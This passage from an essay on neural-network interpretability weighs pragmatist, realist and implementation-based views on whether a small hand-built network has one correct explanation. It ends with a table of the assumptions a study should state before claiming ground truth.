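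Only two rows can pick out the correct pairing alone. The location row does so only if the analyst names the units that make each comparison, and the last row only if the designer wanted to compare pairs. The damage test and the demand for a shorter description also pick it out when used together. The damage test rules out the even count and the rival, and the demand for a shorter description rules out the list of weights.

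### Whether more than one explanation can stand

#### Pragmatists

A pragmatist judges explanations by what people can do with them. On this view, it does not matter that thousands of explanations fit a small XOR network, as long as the ones people use let them predict and control it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions start from different quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both.

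Explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree when part of the system breaks. The correct pairing and the rival pairing give the same sixteen predictions for the intact network, but a technician who relied on the rival would be wrong half the time after the damage.

Pragmatists can reply that the damaged network is another case to predict. Once they add it to the tests, the rival fails, whereas the two versions of mechanics make the same predictions in every test. This is a good reply as long as somebody thinks of the right test before relying on the explanation.

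Prediction and control also cannot be the only goals, or pragmatists would have to prefer the list of weights to every other description. Chirimuuta finds a conflict between prediction and understanding. Artificial networks that model neurons in the brain's motor and visual areas predict the neurons' activity far better than earlier hand-made models did, but they give scientists less understanding. Chirimuuta therefore separates understanding from literal truth, so that scientists can gain understanding from idealisations. The correct pairing would qualify as an idealisation, because it is false of the input 0, 200, 0, 1 but is still the quickest way to see what the network does on almost all other inputs.

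#### Realists

When a system's wiring is fully known, researchers already have one complete causal structure, but it is not what they are looking for. There may also be several true descriptions of the system at different levels above the wiring. Realists, who hold that a system has one causal structure to be found, seem to need the analyst's interests to say which of these it is.

A realist can answer that these descriptions do not compete, and that realism rules out only descriptions with different steps, such as the rival pairing. This answer works well when the parts are obvious, as they are in the hand-built network. In a trained network, where variables are spread over many units, the realist also has to say which redescriptions are faithful to the system. Simplicity may help, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a restriction or preference that researchers bring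 to the evidence, and notes that it does not always narrow the explanations to one.

Braun and colleagues also provide some support for realism. They found that a network has much less freedom in its internal values if it has to tolerate small errors in its weights. In the simplest case, the network has one hidden unit and its output should equal its input. Its two weights could both be 1, or they could be 10 and 0.1. If each weight is too high by 0.1, the first network multiplies its input by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, which is still roughly right, but the second multiplies it by 10.1 × 0.2 = 2.02.

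In larger networks, this kind of robustness ties the hidden values to the task, so the training data fix how similar the hidden states for any two inputs are. The hidden states can still be rotated, which changes the values of individual units. A realist could take the similarities as the fact to discover and treat the choice of axes as a convention. The proof covers networks with two layers of weights and no ReLU or similar function, and simulations suggest the same principles hold more widely. Braun and colleagues found no such effect when networks merely tolerated noisy inputs or performed well on new data. Two networks can generalise equally well but differ internally, which limits what any test of outputs can establish.

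#### Implementation and explanation as separate questions

Geiger and colleagues take a third position. They accept a minimal notion of implementation, which allows any translation, but require more of an explanation. They argue that it is hard to see what anyone could want beyond the minimal notion for one fixed behaviour of one artefact at one time. But people usually also want to know about new inputs and future learning.

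Critics can object that the minimal notion is nearly empty. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that a large enough network implements every algorithm for its task if translations are unrestricted. Finding an algorithm that the network implements would then tell us very little about the network.

Geiger and colleagues reply that even an odd translation gives perfect control. For every question of the form "what if this variable had been different?", it specifies a change to the network that produces the answer. They compare the theorem with older results showing that any agent that behaves successfully must contain certain internal structure. They expect a translation that is foreign to the way a system works to fail when the inputs change, in which case it will not explain much. As they would expect, the rival pairing's translation gives complete control over the network on 0s and 1s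 but breaks down on 0, 1, 0, 2.

This position also makes sense of the network's answer on 0, 200, 0, 1. Under the simpler description, the network misrepresents a pair as matching, but the answer is not a mistake under an exact description, which would include the limit of 199. Geiger and colleagues point out that people may have to prefer a simpler and slightly less accurate algorithm in order to talk of misrepresentation. One reason to prefer it is that a larger system treats such answers as errors and corrects them, so further learning moves the network towards the simple rule.

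The third position handles these cases better than the other two, but it gives no general rule for choosing the translations. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

### What to state before claiming ground truth

Because the verdicts above depend on choices that the wiring does not settle, a study that claims to know the ground truth should publish those choices before it scores any method. For the hand-built network, five statements would be enough:

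| What to state | Possible statement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Two comparisons and the final answer | Scorers could mark the list of weights or the even count as false, when one is too detailed and the other too coarse |
| Allowed mappings | Each comparison corresponds to a group of hidden units, with no change of variables | The rival pairing could pass the damage test |
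| Inputs | Four numbers, each 0 or 1 | The correct pairing could fail because of 0, 200, 0, 1 |
| Interventions | Give a group of units only values that some input produces | Someone could set h₁ and h₂ both to 1, which the mapping reads as a match but the network treats as a difference |
| Equivalent descriptions | "1 if they match" and "1 if they differ" count as the same comparison | An analyst who noticed that h₁ + h₂ is 1 when the pair differs could lose marks for saying so |

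Other purposes would justify different statements. An engineer worried about faulty units would allow interventions that no input produces, and so would need a reference description more detailed than two comparisons. A psychologist would want a wider range of inputs, since the interesting claim is that the network compares relations between things that are new to it.

For a trained network, researchers usually cannot check the statements against one another as completely as a hand calculation allows. They can still report which inputs they sampled, how they chose the interventions, and how well the same kind of mapping scores on a network with random weights. If two groups disagree about whether a method succeeded, they can then see whether they disagree about the network or about what the method was supposed to match.
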